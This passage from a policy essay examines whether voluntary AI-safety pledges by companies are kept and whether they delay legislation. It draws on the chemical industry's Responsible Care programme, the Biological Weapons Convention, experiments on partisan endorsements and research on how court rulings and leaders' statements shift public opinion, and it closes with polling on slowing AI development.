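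Breaking a promise has consequences only if the promise is precise. A company that has promised "appropriate testing" can run one short test and claim it kept its word, but a promise to run particular tests and publish the results a week before release leaves much less room for argument. Outsiders also have to be able to observe what the company does, and someone has to check. The White House commitments of 2023 included no monitoring. Embedding evaluators in companies would make violations more likely to be detected.

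Finally, someone has to be willing and able to impose the loss. Suppose outsiders detect half of all violations but act on only 40% of those. The developer in the example then expects to lose 0.5 × 0.4 × 40, or 8. That is less than the 10 it gains, so it breaks its promise.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The chemical industry is an unusually good case for studying what companies do after making a promise that nobody enforces. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on safety and pollution that every member had to adopt.

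The codes covered more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The one on pollution called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year in a report that its chief executive signed and no outsider had to check. The association could expel members who persistently ignored the codes, but one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It had never expelled a member for this when Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme.

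King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with non-members using the emissions reports that factories file with the US Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then calculated whether each facility emitted more or less than expected for its size and the kind of chemicals it made.

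Companies that polluted more than others in their part of the industry were more likely to be members. They may have had the most to learn from other members, but they also had the most to gain from a badge that made them look like everyone else, which King and Lenox call a smoke screen. Members improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly, by about a ninth of the standard deviation in companies' yearly improvement. This difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that estimate relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They were therefore more confident that membership hadn't helped than that it had done harm.

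King and Lenox's estimates imply that non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by only about 2. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but that alone doesn't show that the programme worked. One explanation they offer for the gap is that campaigners and regulators turned their attention to companies outside the programme. Another possibility is that members reported their emissions more carefully at first, which would have made them look dirtier than they were and might have left them fewer easy improvements to make later.

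These findings fit the sceptics' view, since members who broke their commitments were unlikely to be caught and had little to lose. If the sceptics are right, outside checks should help, and from 2005 the association required members to obtain third-party certification. But Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant average effect on accidents in a sample of 1,136 facilities. An auditor who confirms that a plant follows its procedures may not learn whether they reduce pollution, and may have no power to punish the plant if they don't.

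Results on accidents before certification were more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership made accidents less likely. To account for companies choosing whether to join, they used regulatory pressure over pollution, which affected that choice but shouldn't have affected accidents directly. Their result is compatible with King and Lenox's. An explosion destroys the company's own property and is hard to hide, so a company has good reason to follow safety advice voluntarily. It has less reason to cut emissions that mostly harm other people.

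King and Lenox contrast the programme with self-regulation in American nuclear power, which the sociologist Joseph Rees judged very successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The nuclear industry's own institute inspected plants, backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that could close them. The institute twice passed its assessment to the commission, and one of those cases ended in a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so each company had less to gain from cheating. King and Lenox propose that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who can investigate a company and have no stake in protecting it.

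Responsible Care still exists. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that third parties audit nearly 1,200 member facilities and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Those figures cover only members, so they can't show whether members did better than other companies.

### The renunciation of biological weapons

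Governments have also made promises that nobody could check. By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both possessed advanced biological weapons, as Tucker and Mahan (2009) describe in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme without asking for anything in return. He also backed a British proposal for a treaty banning such weapons, which gave the negotiations new momentum.

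American officials doubted that the Soviet Union would ever accept inspections on its territory, according to Cross (2021). In 1971 the Soviets agreed to support a treaty, but only one without verification. The United States and Britain accepted this because a ban without the Soviet Union would have achieved little. Governments finalised the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons.

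The United States has had no offensive programme since 1969, according to NTI's *United States Biological Overview*. The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments had no right to inspect the site, so they couldn't prove otherwise. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

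Nixon's example helped to produce a treaty that the Soviet Union signed, but it didn't change what the Soviet Union did. Sceptics can point out that Soviet leaders ran little risk of detection, since they faced no foreign inspectors and no free press. But the Soviet Union couldn't inspect American laboratories either. If its leaders suspected that the United States had kept a secret programme, they may have continued theirs out of fear, as a developer in a stag hunt races when it doubts its rival's promise. Inspections would have helped in either case, by deterring cheats and reassuring governments that were willing to comply.

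American compliance is harder for the sceptics to explain, though not impossible. With its nuclear arsenal, the United States may have had little to gain from biological weapons, and journalists or members of Congress might have exposed a secret programme. Comfort with inspections does not explain its compliance. Negotiators spent about a decade on ways to verify the convention, but according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

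### Costs without law and promises kept unchecked

Defenders of voluntary commitments reply that employees and customers, as well as courts and regulators, can punish a company for breaking its promises. Employees can resign or talk to journalists, a serious threat to an AI company that depends on a few hundred researchers its rivals would gladly hire. Customers can write a company's promises into their contracts and leave if it breaks them. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King observes that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from nongovernmental organisations or the threat of government regulation.

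All of these losses can count towards *C*, so the reply is compatible with the sceptics' condition, but it does mean that a company can lose something by breaking a voluntary promise. Whether reputation is enough depends on whether people can tell one company from another. Industry polls showed that Americans mostly couldn't do this with chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so one careless company damaged the reputations of all the others. There are far fewer frontier AI developers, and several are household names, which should make it easier to blame the one that broke its word. But Responsible Care also relied on embarrassing laggards in front of other chief executives. The association considered this its most effective form of pressure, yet members' emissions fell no faster than other companies'.

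A stronger objection is that people sometimes keep promises when they could safely break them. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that people lie less than game theory suggests. They also mention experiments in which people playing the prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes treated it as a coordination game, cooperating if they expected the other player to. These players resemble Bicchieri's norm followers. The boards of companies competing for billions of dollars may not behave the same way.

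The condition is worth testing only if *C* is limited to losses that other people impose. A sceptic could answer that the players would have felt guilty about cheating, and that guilt is a cost too. But if *C* includes any feeling that might have led someone to keep a promise, every kept promise satisfies the condition and no evidence could count against it.

### What would tell the two explanations apart

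Companies may keep a promise because they fear the consequences of breaking it or because they expect others to keep theirs. How they react to learning more about each other doesn't necessarily reveal which. The Saudi husbands who learned that their neighbours approved of women working may have felt free to follow a norm they already liked, or they may have stopped fearing their neighbours' disapproval. Likewise, a developer that stops testing soon after a rival does may have lost faith in a shared norm, or it may have more to gain from skipping tests now that its rival is moving faster.

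A more informative test would change the chance of detection without changing what companies believe about one another. A government could take sites where companies had all made the same promise, choose half at random to inspect, and tell each site in advance whether it would be inspected. If fear of detection matters, the sites expecting inspection should keep the promise more often. If the others kept it just as often, that would favour the norm explanation, unless staff or journalists were likely to expose them anyway. The certification of chemical plants in 2005 was a rough version of this test, but the association didn't choose plants at random, and nobody knows how much a plant stood to lose by failing an audit.

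There are too few frontier developers for a randomized trial to reveal much about AI. Researchers could instead compare how often a company keeps promises that outsiders can easily check, such as publishing a report, with how often it keeps promises they can't, such as restricting which employees can copy a model. The gap should be large if the company keeps promises only to avoid the consequences of being caught, and smaller if it is following a norm. Researchers would have to allow for the fact that promises that are easy to check may also be easier to keep. Much of the evidence on the promises outsiders can't easily check will probably come late, from lawsuits, leaks and former employees, and it will be most useful where it shows what a company did when it thought nobody would find out.

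## The view that pledges and endorsements can make policy harder to pass

If a promise persuades legislators that they needn't pass a law, and the company then behaves as it would have done anyway, the public may be worse off than if the company had said nothing. Even a promise that the company keeps can do harm if it prevents a law that would have required more.

A voluntary pledge can make a law look unnecessary because people believe that someone is already dealing with the problem. This effect is called substitution. Endorsements can also make a policy harder to pass through partisan reaction, in which voters of one party turn against a policy because a leader of the other party backs it. Partisan reaction doesn't require a pledge, only a speaker whom many people dislike. If companies pledge to test their models, substitution may leave voters in favour of testing but less interested in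 a law, whereas a partisan reaction turns some of them against testing itself.

### Why a company might pledge early

Suppose a proposed law would cost a company 10 and has a 60% chance of passing, so the company expects to lose 6. A voluntary pledge would cost it 1.5. If the pledge cut the law's chances to 30%, the company's expected loss would fall to 4.5 (3 from the law and 1.5 from the pledge), so it would make the pledge. If the law had only a 10% chance of passing, even a pledge that was certain to stop it would save the company just 1, less than the pledge would cost. Companies that use pledges to prevent laws can therefore be expected to make them when a law seems likely to pass, and to promise only as much as it takes to satisfy legislators.

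Neil Malhotra, a political economist, suggests in an article for Stanford GSB (2019) that companies may do more than the law requires to convince citizens, activists and politicians that strict regulation is unnecessary. For example, stock exchanges may prevent a tax by adopting circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall sharply. Winning customers may not explain why companies do this, because some evidence suggests that customers care about price and not much about corporate responsibility.

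Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model a company that activists can boycott. If there is no regulator, the company is worse off for being able to regulate itself, because activists may keep up a costly boycott until it does. If there is a regulator, the company is better off for having this option, because it can regulate itself to forestall a law. Activists then boycott the company to make a law more likely, so they may be disappointed when it gives in, even if it does roughly what they had been asking for.

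Whether the public loses depends on how much the pledge achieves. Suppose a law would prevent 100 units of harm and has a 60% chance of passing, so it prevents 60 units on average. A pledge then lowers the law's chance of passing to 30%, and the public relies on the pledge if the law fails. If the pledge would prevent 60 units, the average rises to 72. If it would prevent only 20, the average falls to 44, and if the company ignores the pledge, the average falls to 30. The public breaks even if the pledge prevents about 43% as much harm as the law would. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) makes a similar point without the numbers. It argues that self-regulation can be cheaper to run than public regulation, but that society benefits only if companies' efforts are genuine.

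### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

Pledges can substitute for laws only if people who would otherwise want a law settle for a pledge. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether they do. The researchers ran experiments to measure how voters, activists and government officials, all of whom can press for environmental regulation, responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. The conservation group Audubon helped them study the activists.

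Relatively modest programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. This is more surprising for activists and officials, who should be better at spotting a weak promise, than for voters, who often know little about a policy. Still, changing what officials want in an experiment isn't the same as changing the law, and in a real debate critics can tell them that the promise is inadequate.

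The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. This could help companies overcome a free-rider problem. Each company benefits if a law fails, whether or not it has pledged, so each would rather leave the pledging to others. Suppose six companies face the law in the earlier example, and each pledge lowers the law's chances of passing by 5 percentage points. A company that pledges saves 0.5 and spends 1.5, so none of them pledges. Now suppose that the first five pledges together lower the law's chances only from 60% to 50%, but the sixth lowers them to 30%. If the other five have pledged, the last company saves 2 by joining them, which is more than the 1.5 it spends. Each company will join if it expects all the others to, which makes pledging a stag hunt. A government that brings the six together makes it easier for them to coordinate.

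The White House Accord of September 2026 resembles this case, because its six signatories include all the main frontier developers. According to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), they signed as calls for tighter guardrails were mounting. The timing is consistent with substitution, but also with the companies having become more worried about their own technology, so it doesn't show why they signed.

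### When a pledge makes a law more popular

Defenders of pledges reply that pledges can make a law easier to pass. Once a company has let outsiders test its models, its rivals will find it harder to argue that such testing is impossible or ruinous. The company may even want a law so that its competitors bear the same expense. Amodei asked for such a law when he urged governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies.

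Some experimental evidence supports the reply. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. A company's announcement might have led people to think the private sector was already dealing with the problem, or it might have made them aware of the problem for the first time. The announcements could increase public support for legislation, although the effect depended on people's political orientation.

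This seems to contradict Malhotra and colleagues, but the proposed laws were different. In the studies of eggs and forestry, the law would have required the practice companies were adopting. In the environmental experiments, the government rules were much stricter than the companies' modest programmes. Perhaps a pledge makes people more willing to require what it promises and less willing to go beyond it. If so, the accord should increase support for a bill that requires outside audits, since the companies have already promised an outside auditor, and reduce support for a bill that limits how fast they may advance.

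Events in Congress around the time of the accord don't help much in deciding between these arguments. Two weeks before the signing, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that Trump still opposed regulation, so a law was already unlikely to pass. On the day of the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). That sounds like a pledge substituting for a law, but the pledge could have done little to reduce the law's already low chances.

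### When the other party endorses a policy

Partisan reaction can defeat a policy that most people supported before anyone endorsed it. Suppose 60% of each party's voters support a bill. A president endorses it, which raises support to 75% in the president's party and lowers it to 40% in the other. If the parties are the same size, overall support falls only from 60% to 57.5%. But legislators from the other party now risk annoying most of their own voters if they vote for the bill. Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of 100 votes, so passing one usually requires some of those legislators' support.

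An experiment on automatic voter registration produced this kind of reaction. Under automatic registration, a state registers eligible citizens to vote when they deal with a state agency, usually to get a driving licence. Oregon introduced it first, in 2016, and by June 2019 another 17 states had adopted it, including some under Republican control. It had largely avoided the party conflict over other changes to American elections.

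In October 2018, researchers gave 1,000 American adults a short description of the reform. A randomly chosen fifth read nothing more. The rest also read that Democratic leaders, Republican leaders, both parties or election administrators supported it, saying it improved elections. Participants then predicted on five-point scales how the reform would affect the fairness and legitimacy of elections, problems in running them, turnout and fraud.

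People who read that Democratic leaders supported the reform rated its effect on fairness 0.35 points lower, on average, than people who read about no endorsement. The drop came from Republicans and independents, who also expected more problems in running elections. Democrats hardly changed their views. Democrats who read that Republican leaders supported the reform showed at most a faint negative reaction, which wasn't statistically significant. The researchers had not expected this asymmetry and couldn't explain it.

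None of the endorsements clearly improved people's expectations, even when the speaker was from their own party. This is some evidence against the idea that a leader's support will at least win over the leader's own side. But each version had only about 200 readers, and fewer from any one party, so the experiment could have missed moderate effects. The researchers also regretted not asking whether people supported the reform. Republicans thought worse of it after a Democratic endorsement, but some may still have been willing to see it pass.

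### What divided state legislators over AI

A party leader's endorsement is only one of the things that can make a new issue partisan. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied American state legislators when neither party had a settled position on AI. They surveyed 129 legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and examined debates over AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. About 65% of the legislators surveyed thought it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties differed more on how to regulate it, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans preferring formal government regulation to looser oversight.

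Jacobson and colleagues identify four possible triggers of partisan conflict: how supporters describe the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican sponsored a bill on software that courts use to assess defendants before trial. Its supporters first presented it as a protection against racial bias, and it narrowly got through committee. The sponsor then agreed to drop a requirement that the software be free of bias and to focus on transparency, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously.

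The type of rule mattered more in Illinois. Both parties supported a 2019 bill that required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity when relying solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person. A small group of Republicans voted against it, although it had no means of enforcement.

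Jacobson and colleagues suggest that Democrats accepted the weaker rules as a step towards stronger ones, while Republicans may have hoped to prevent them. One Democrat warned that notifying applicants might do nothing about discrimination and could help employers justify using AI. If that was right, a weak law can take the place of a stronger one, as a pledge can, and support from both parties isn't a sign that they will agree on what to do next.

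Only about 2% of the legislators the researchers contacted took part, and every bill in the study became law. The study is therefore better evidence of how supporters kept a bill from becoming partisan than of how often partisanship stopped one from passing.

### An experiment on political statements about AI

Parties look for issues that set them apart, so one would expect politicians to have divided voters over AI early if they could do so easily. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, investigated why they hadn't. In October and early November 2024, they ran a preregistered experiment, with its plan filed in advance, on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy.

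Participants read either no statement or one of three statements from an invented politician about the economic effects of AI and automation. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology, while in the pessimistic one he or she predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene, and whether participants would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

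Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The optimistic statement lowered demand for intervention by 2.6 points and willingness to sign by 3 points. The balanced statement raised demand for intervention by 4 points but lowered willingness to sign by 3.5 points.

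The statements also brought people's views closer together. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI, and the pessimistic one mostly worried people who had been optimistic. Reactions didn't differ significantly between participants on the left and right. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties had said so little about AI, since parties gain little from raising an issue if doing so moves voters towards the middle and makes them less active. The effects on policy preferences had disappeared when the researchers resurveyed 2,991 of the participants about two months later.

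The experiment shows that people don't automatically split into camps when they hear a political argument about AI. It can't show what happens when the argument comes from Trump or one of his opponents, because participants had no existing feelings about an invented politician. Also, the statements were about jobs, while most of the official AI commitments concern safety.

Republicans' and Democrats' views of AI companies were roughly equal in 2024 but have diverged under the Trump administration, according to The Washington Times (2026). Not every such gap should be attributed to what leaders have said, however. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Republican officials were already less supportive of AI regulation in 2022 and 2023.

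### Speakers from outside party politics

If the speaker causes the reaction, a different speaker, such as an academic, might avoid it. In Jacobson and colleagues' survey of legislators, both parties ranked academics second, on average, among the people to consult about AI's ethical and social effects, although Republicans gave private companies much more weight than Democrats did.

Two debates in Colorado are consistent with this. In 2021, insurers opposed a bill on AI in insurance pricing, while civil rights and consumer groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition in schools and law enforcement, and it passed with some Republican votes. The academics may have helped, but so may the lack of well-organised industry opposition. Only two witnesses opposed the facial recognition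 bill, while more than a dozen opposed the insurance bill or asked for radical changes to it.

Religious leaders are another possibility. The Institute for Family Studies found in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that American voters agreed more with a statement about AI by Pope Leo XIV than with statements by a Republican senator, two executives and Trump's adviser Sacks. But the pope had asked AI developers to "cultivate moral discernment", which is easier to agree with than the senator's claim that AI works against the working man. To isolate the effect of the speaker, the researchers would have had to attribute the same words to different people.

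The voter registration experiment kept the wording nearly constant across endorsers. Support from election administrators, or from both parties together, caused no clear partisan reaction, but it also didn't make people expect better results from the reform. Endorsers like these may be useful mainly because they don't provoke partisan opposition. The employees who called in July 2026 for international work on pacing might have the same advantage, as long as voters don't associate them with one party.

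### What each side predicts for AI

Those who worry that pledges will substitute for laws predict that companies will make new pledges when a strict bill gains support, and that the bill's opponents will cite those pledges as a reason to wait. Defenders of pledges predict that bills will increasingly copy what companies have already promised, and that companies will oppose those bills less. Both could be right if legislators turn the pledges into law and then pass nothing stricter. The two sides would then disagree about whether a stricter law had ever been likely to pass.

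Partisan reaction should affect support for each policy differently. If prominent Democrats campaign for pacing, Republican support for it should fall, especially with Trump already opposed to a slowdown. Trump has endorsed the accord, and Basu summed up part of its message to companies as "police yourselves", so Democrats who react against Trump may reject self-regulation and want a law more than before. Substitution would instead make these Democrats want a law less. Among Republicans, loyalty to Trump and substitution would both reduce support for a law, so the two effects should be easier to tell apart among Democrats.

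## Do leaders' statements change what the public thinks?

Substitution and partisan reaction both depend on voters changing their minds when someone speaks. This is hard to study, because leaders mostly talk about issues that are already in the news, and opinion may be changing for other reasons. Some of the best evidence comes from two US Supreme Court rulings, because researchers surveyed the same people before and after each one.

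### The same-sex marriage ruling of 2015

In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples nationwide had a right to marry. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, studied the decision with an experiment and a series of surveys.

Before the US Supreme Court ruled on same-sex marriage, researchers gave more than 1,600 people one of two versions of a news article, one predicting that the Court would rule in favour and the other that it would rule against (ABA Journal, *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*). According to Princeton SPIA's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017), people led to expect a favourable ruling gave higher estimates of public support for same-sex marriage. They also expressed more favourable attitudes themselves, both to same-sex marriage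 and to gay people.

For the surveys, Tankard and Paluck questioned 1,063 people in five waves over about five months. Immediately after the real ruling, participants thought that many more Americans supported same-sex marriage than they had previously believed, but their own opinions didn't change. Answering the same questions repeatedly might have affected what people said, but Tankard and Paluck found the same pattern when they used separate data to compare different people before and after the ruling.

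The surveys had no control group, because everyone in the country could hear about the ruling. People also saw the celebrations that followed, and may have learned more from those than from the ruling itself. Participants in the experiment read only a prediction of the ruling, so they had no celebrations to go by, but a short article about a possible ruling isn't much like an actual one. Both methods showed a change in perceived norms, which is fairly good evidence that an official decision can cause one.

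The experiment and the surveys gave different results on personal attitudes, and it isn't obvious why. People in the experiment answered soon after reading the article, so they may have reported a passing impression or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. People in the surveys had been hearing arguments about same-sex marriage for years, and one more event may not have been enough to change their minds.

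The size of the change is also hard to determine. *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, in Behavioral Scientist, reports that the increase in perceived support was twice as large as the increase in personal support over the previous 15 years. Polls showed personal support rising by about 20 percentage points over that period. If the comparison is in percentage points, people's estimates of public support rose by about 40 points almost overnight. That seems too large, so the comparison probably uses some other scale. It still suggests that the change was large for survey research.

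Liberals and conservatives both revised their estimates of public opinion. This is some evidence against Nadler's argument that people respond to law mainly as members of groups, at least for beliefs about what the public thinks.

### Why a decision can tell people what others think

As McAdams suggested, people may learn about public opinion from a court, but only if they think judges pay attention to it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that most Americans support same-sex marriage. She also thinks the Court has an 80% chance of ruling in favour if most people support it, and a 40% chance if they don't. If the Court rules in favour, she should raise her estimate of the chance of majority support from 50% to about 67% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4)), even if she still disapproves of same-sex marriage herself.

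A court ruling tells people nothing about what others think if they believe the judges would have ruled the same way whatever the public wanted. Similarly, when a president who has always opposed regulation opposes it again, listeners learn little about what other Americans want, because they could have predicted the statement. They might learn more from an unexpected statement, such as a company head's request for a slowdown that would cost the company money, but only if they think public opinion influenced it.

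### The abortion ruling of 2022

In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the Supreme Court went against majority public opinion when it overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had given abortion constitutional protection. A draft of the ruling leaked in May 2022, and the Court issued the final version in June.

For *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights* (2023), Clark, Paluck and colleagues used a survey they happened to have run in April, before the ruling leaked. They surveyed the same people again less than two weeks after the leak and once more after the official ruling (Stanford Graduate School of Business, *How the Supreme Court's Abortion Ruling Played*). The three waves produced 5,489 interviews, and the researchers also used cross-sectional surveys from the same three points.

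As in 2015, personal opinions hardly changed, but this time perceived norms moved away from the ruling. After the Court restricted abortion rights, people gave higher estimates of how many Americans supported those rights. According to Behavioral Scientist, the change after the leak was half as large as the change after the marriage ruling.

Clark and colleagues credit the extensive news coverage of opposition to overturning *Roe*. Dartmouth's *Support Rises for Abortion Rights After High Court Ruling* (2023) adds that a large majority of the coverage presented the Court as possibly going against public opinion. People who read such coverage learned about both the Court's decision and public opinion, but only what they learned about public opinion was information about the norm.

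This explanation fits the facts, but the researchers didn't vary the coverage, so they couldn't test it directly. People might also have noticed protests, or talked about abortion more with friends who turned out to support it. A better test would give everyone the same news of a ruling and tell only half of them how the public had reacted.

In the Dartmouth article, Sean Westwood, one of the researchers, says that support for abortion rights rose after the decision. That is stronger than the published finding that the ruling did not directly influence personal opinions. The ruling did influence some other beliefs, including whether people thought abortion was constitutionally legal. It also caused large changes in opinions of the Court, and those changes differed by party.

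The two cases suggest that an official decision can, within weeks, change what people think others believe, and that the direction of the change depends on what they hear about the public's reaction. A president who endorses an AI policy against loud, widely reported opposition could convince people that the policy is less popular than they had thought. An endorsement alone would probably have a smaller effect than either ruling, because the rulings changed the law and dominated the news.

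### Attitudes over a longer period

Five months may be too short to see attitudes change. The McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.* describes research over a longer period. Massachusetts legalised same-sex marriage in 2004, and 34 other states and Washington, D.C., followed before the Supreme Court ruled. Anti-gay bias declined more sharply in states that had passed their own legislation.

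Legislators are more likely to pass such a law where attitudes are already changing, so the laws may partly result from the decline. According to Courthouse News, attitudes in some other states became more negative, especially after the federal ruling. The researchers suggested that people may have reacted against a change they felt outsiders had imposed on them, but called this evidence tentative.

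If they are right, who makes a decision may affect whether people accept it. It would also mean that a short survey panel can miss slow changes in attitudes that follow the perceived norm, and hostile changes limited to particular places.

### When one person speaks

Most statements about AI come from individual politicians and executives, not from institutions that issue formal decisions, such as courts. Political scientists call such a person's position an elite cue if people use it as a shortcut in forming their own. For example, someone who knows little about model testing may support it because a senator they trust does.

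In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (2017), David Broockman and Daniel Butler tested this with real politicians. American state legislators sent their constituents official letters, whose contents the researchers assigned at random. Some letters stated the legislator's position on an issue and argued for it at length, while others gave little justification. The constituents later answered a telephone survey that appeared unrelated to the letters.

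Voters often adopted the position their legislator took, even when the letter gave hardly any reasons. They also did not think worse of a legislator who took a position they had previously opposed. Because voters were randomly assigned their letters, this is stronger evidence than the court surveys that a leader can change personal attitudes. It also helps explain Snyder and Borghard's finding that leaders face few audience costs, since a politician who can persuade voters risks less by disagreeing with them.

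However, the legislators had favourable conditions, because a letter from one's own representative arrives without a reply from the other party. By contrast, when Amodei called for pacing, people could hear within days that Trump opposed slowing down.

Leaders can affect behaviour as well as opinions. In March 2020 Jair Bolsonaro, then president of Brazil, publicly dismissed the dangers of COVID-19 and advised against isolation. In *More than Words*, Nicolás Ajzenman, Tiago Cavalcanti and Daniel Da Mata used location data from millions of mobile phones to compare places where Bolsonaro had strong support with places where he had less. Before he spoke, there was no significant difference in social distancing trends between the two groups. Afterwards, distancing weakened where his support was strong, relative to the other places.

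People there may have come to think the virus was less dangerous, or they may have expected their neighbours to go out and felt less obliged to stay in, which would be a change in the perceived norm. The phone data can't distinguish between these explanations. Bolsonaro was also recommending something many people already wanted to do, and a president who asked them to give something up might have persuaded fewer of them.

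Company heads can also influence public opinion, though not necessarily because of who they are. In 2015 Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, criticised a religious freedom law in Indiana, saying it could permit discrimination against gay people. In *Assessing the Impact of CEO Activism*, Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel told some survey participants about this concern, attributing it to different sources. Hearing the concern reduced support for the law by about as much when it was attributed to a politician as when it was attributed to Cook. Cook's statement also made people more willing to buy Apple products, particularly if they supported same-sex marriage.

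That last result matters for the sceptics' view of promises. If customers reward an executive for taking a popular position, the executive has a reason to take it whether or not the company plans to act on it. An AI company could call for caution to attract customers, then release its next model early to attract more.

### Warnings about extinction and worries about the present

After the statement on extinction risk in May 2023, some critics feared that talk of catastrophe would distract people from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments that tested this. The 10,800 participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised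 its benefits.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. In every group, people worried much more about the immediate harms. So the critics seem to have been wrong about public concern, but this doesn't settle whether such warnings distract legislators, who have time for only a few bills and must choose between issues.

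The experiment shows that a message about AI risk can change personal attitudes, at least briefly. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment with an invented politician, however, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared about two months later.

Surveys on particular statements give some idea of how much the speaker contributes. In a poll conducted between 29 May and 1 June 2026, YouGov (2026) presented five comments about AI, lightly edited, without telling participants who had made them. They found the following levels of agreement:

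| Idea in the statement | Speaker, whom participants weren't told | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI does not know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean | Pope Leo XIV | 83% |
| AI will open up ways of doing things that nobody can yet imagine | Sundar Pichai, Google | 65% |
| People can embrace AI to relieve suffering if they keep their capacity for relationship and love | Pope Leo XIV | 61% |
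| AI will change jobs as earlier technologies did | Sam Altman, OpenAI | 54% |
| If anybody builds artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die | Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI researcher | 22% |

The pope had also come out ahead when the Institute for Family Studies tested statements about AI. Much of his apparent influence could come from saying things that most people already believed, rather than from his moral authority. In the YouGov poll, his statements did well without his name attached, and people who disliked him agreed with his ideas about as often as people who liked him.

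Half of the poll's participants disagreed with Yudkowsky's statement, but 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Most people who wanted it to go slower therefore can't have been persuaded that AI would otherwise kill everyone. Jobs and the economy may explain more of their unease. Only 17% expected AI's economic effects to be mostly or entirely positive, while 41% expected them to be mostly or entirely negative.

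### What Americans thought before the calls for a slowdown

A majority of Americans already wanted AI development to slow down when Amodei and other heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, so that majority is not evidence that they persuaded the public. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group that favours regulation, cites two earlier polls. In a YouGov poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in August 2023, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development. In an Ipsos poll in March 2026, 66% of Americans agreed that development needed to slow down.

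Stronger measures were also popular. Just under two thirds of adults surveyed for the Future of Life Institute (2025) supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe. That figure may be high, because the institute campaigns for such measures and "until safety is proven" is an appealing condition. Shortly before the calls for a slowdown, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator existed. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

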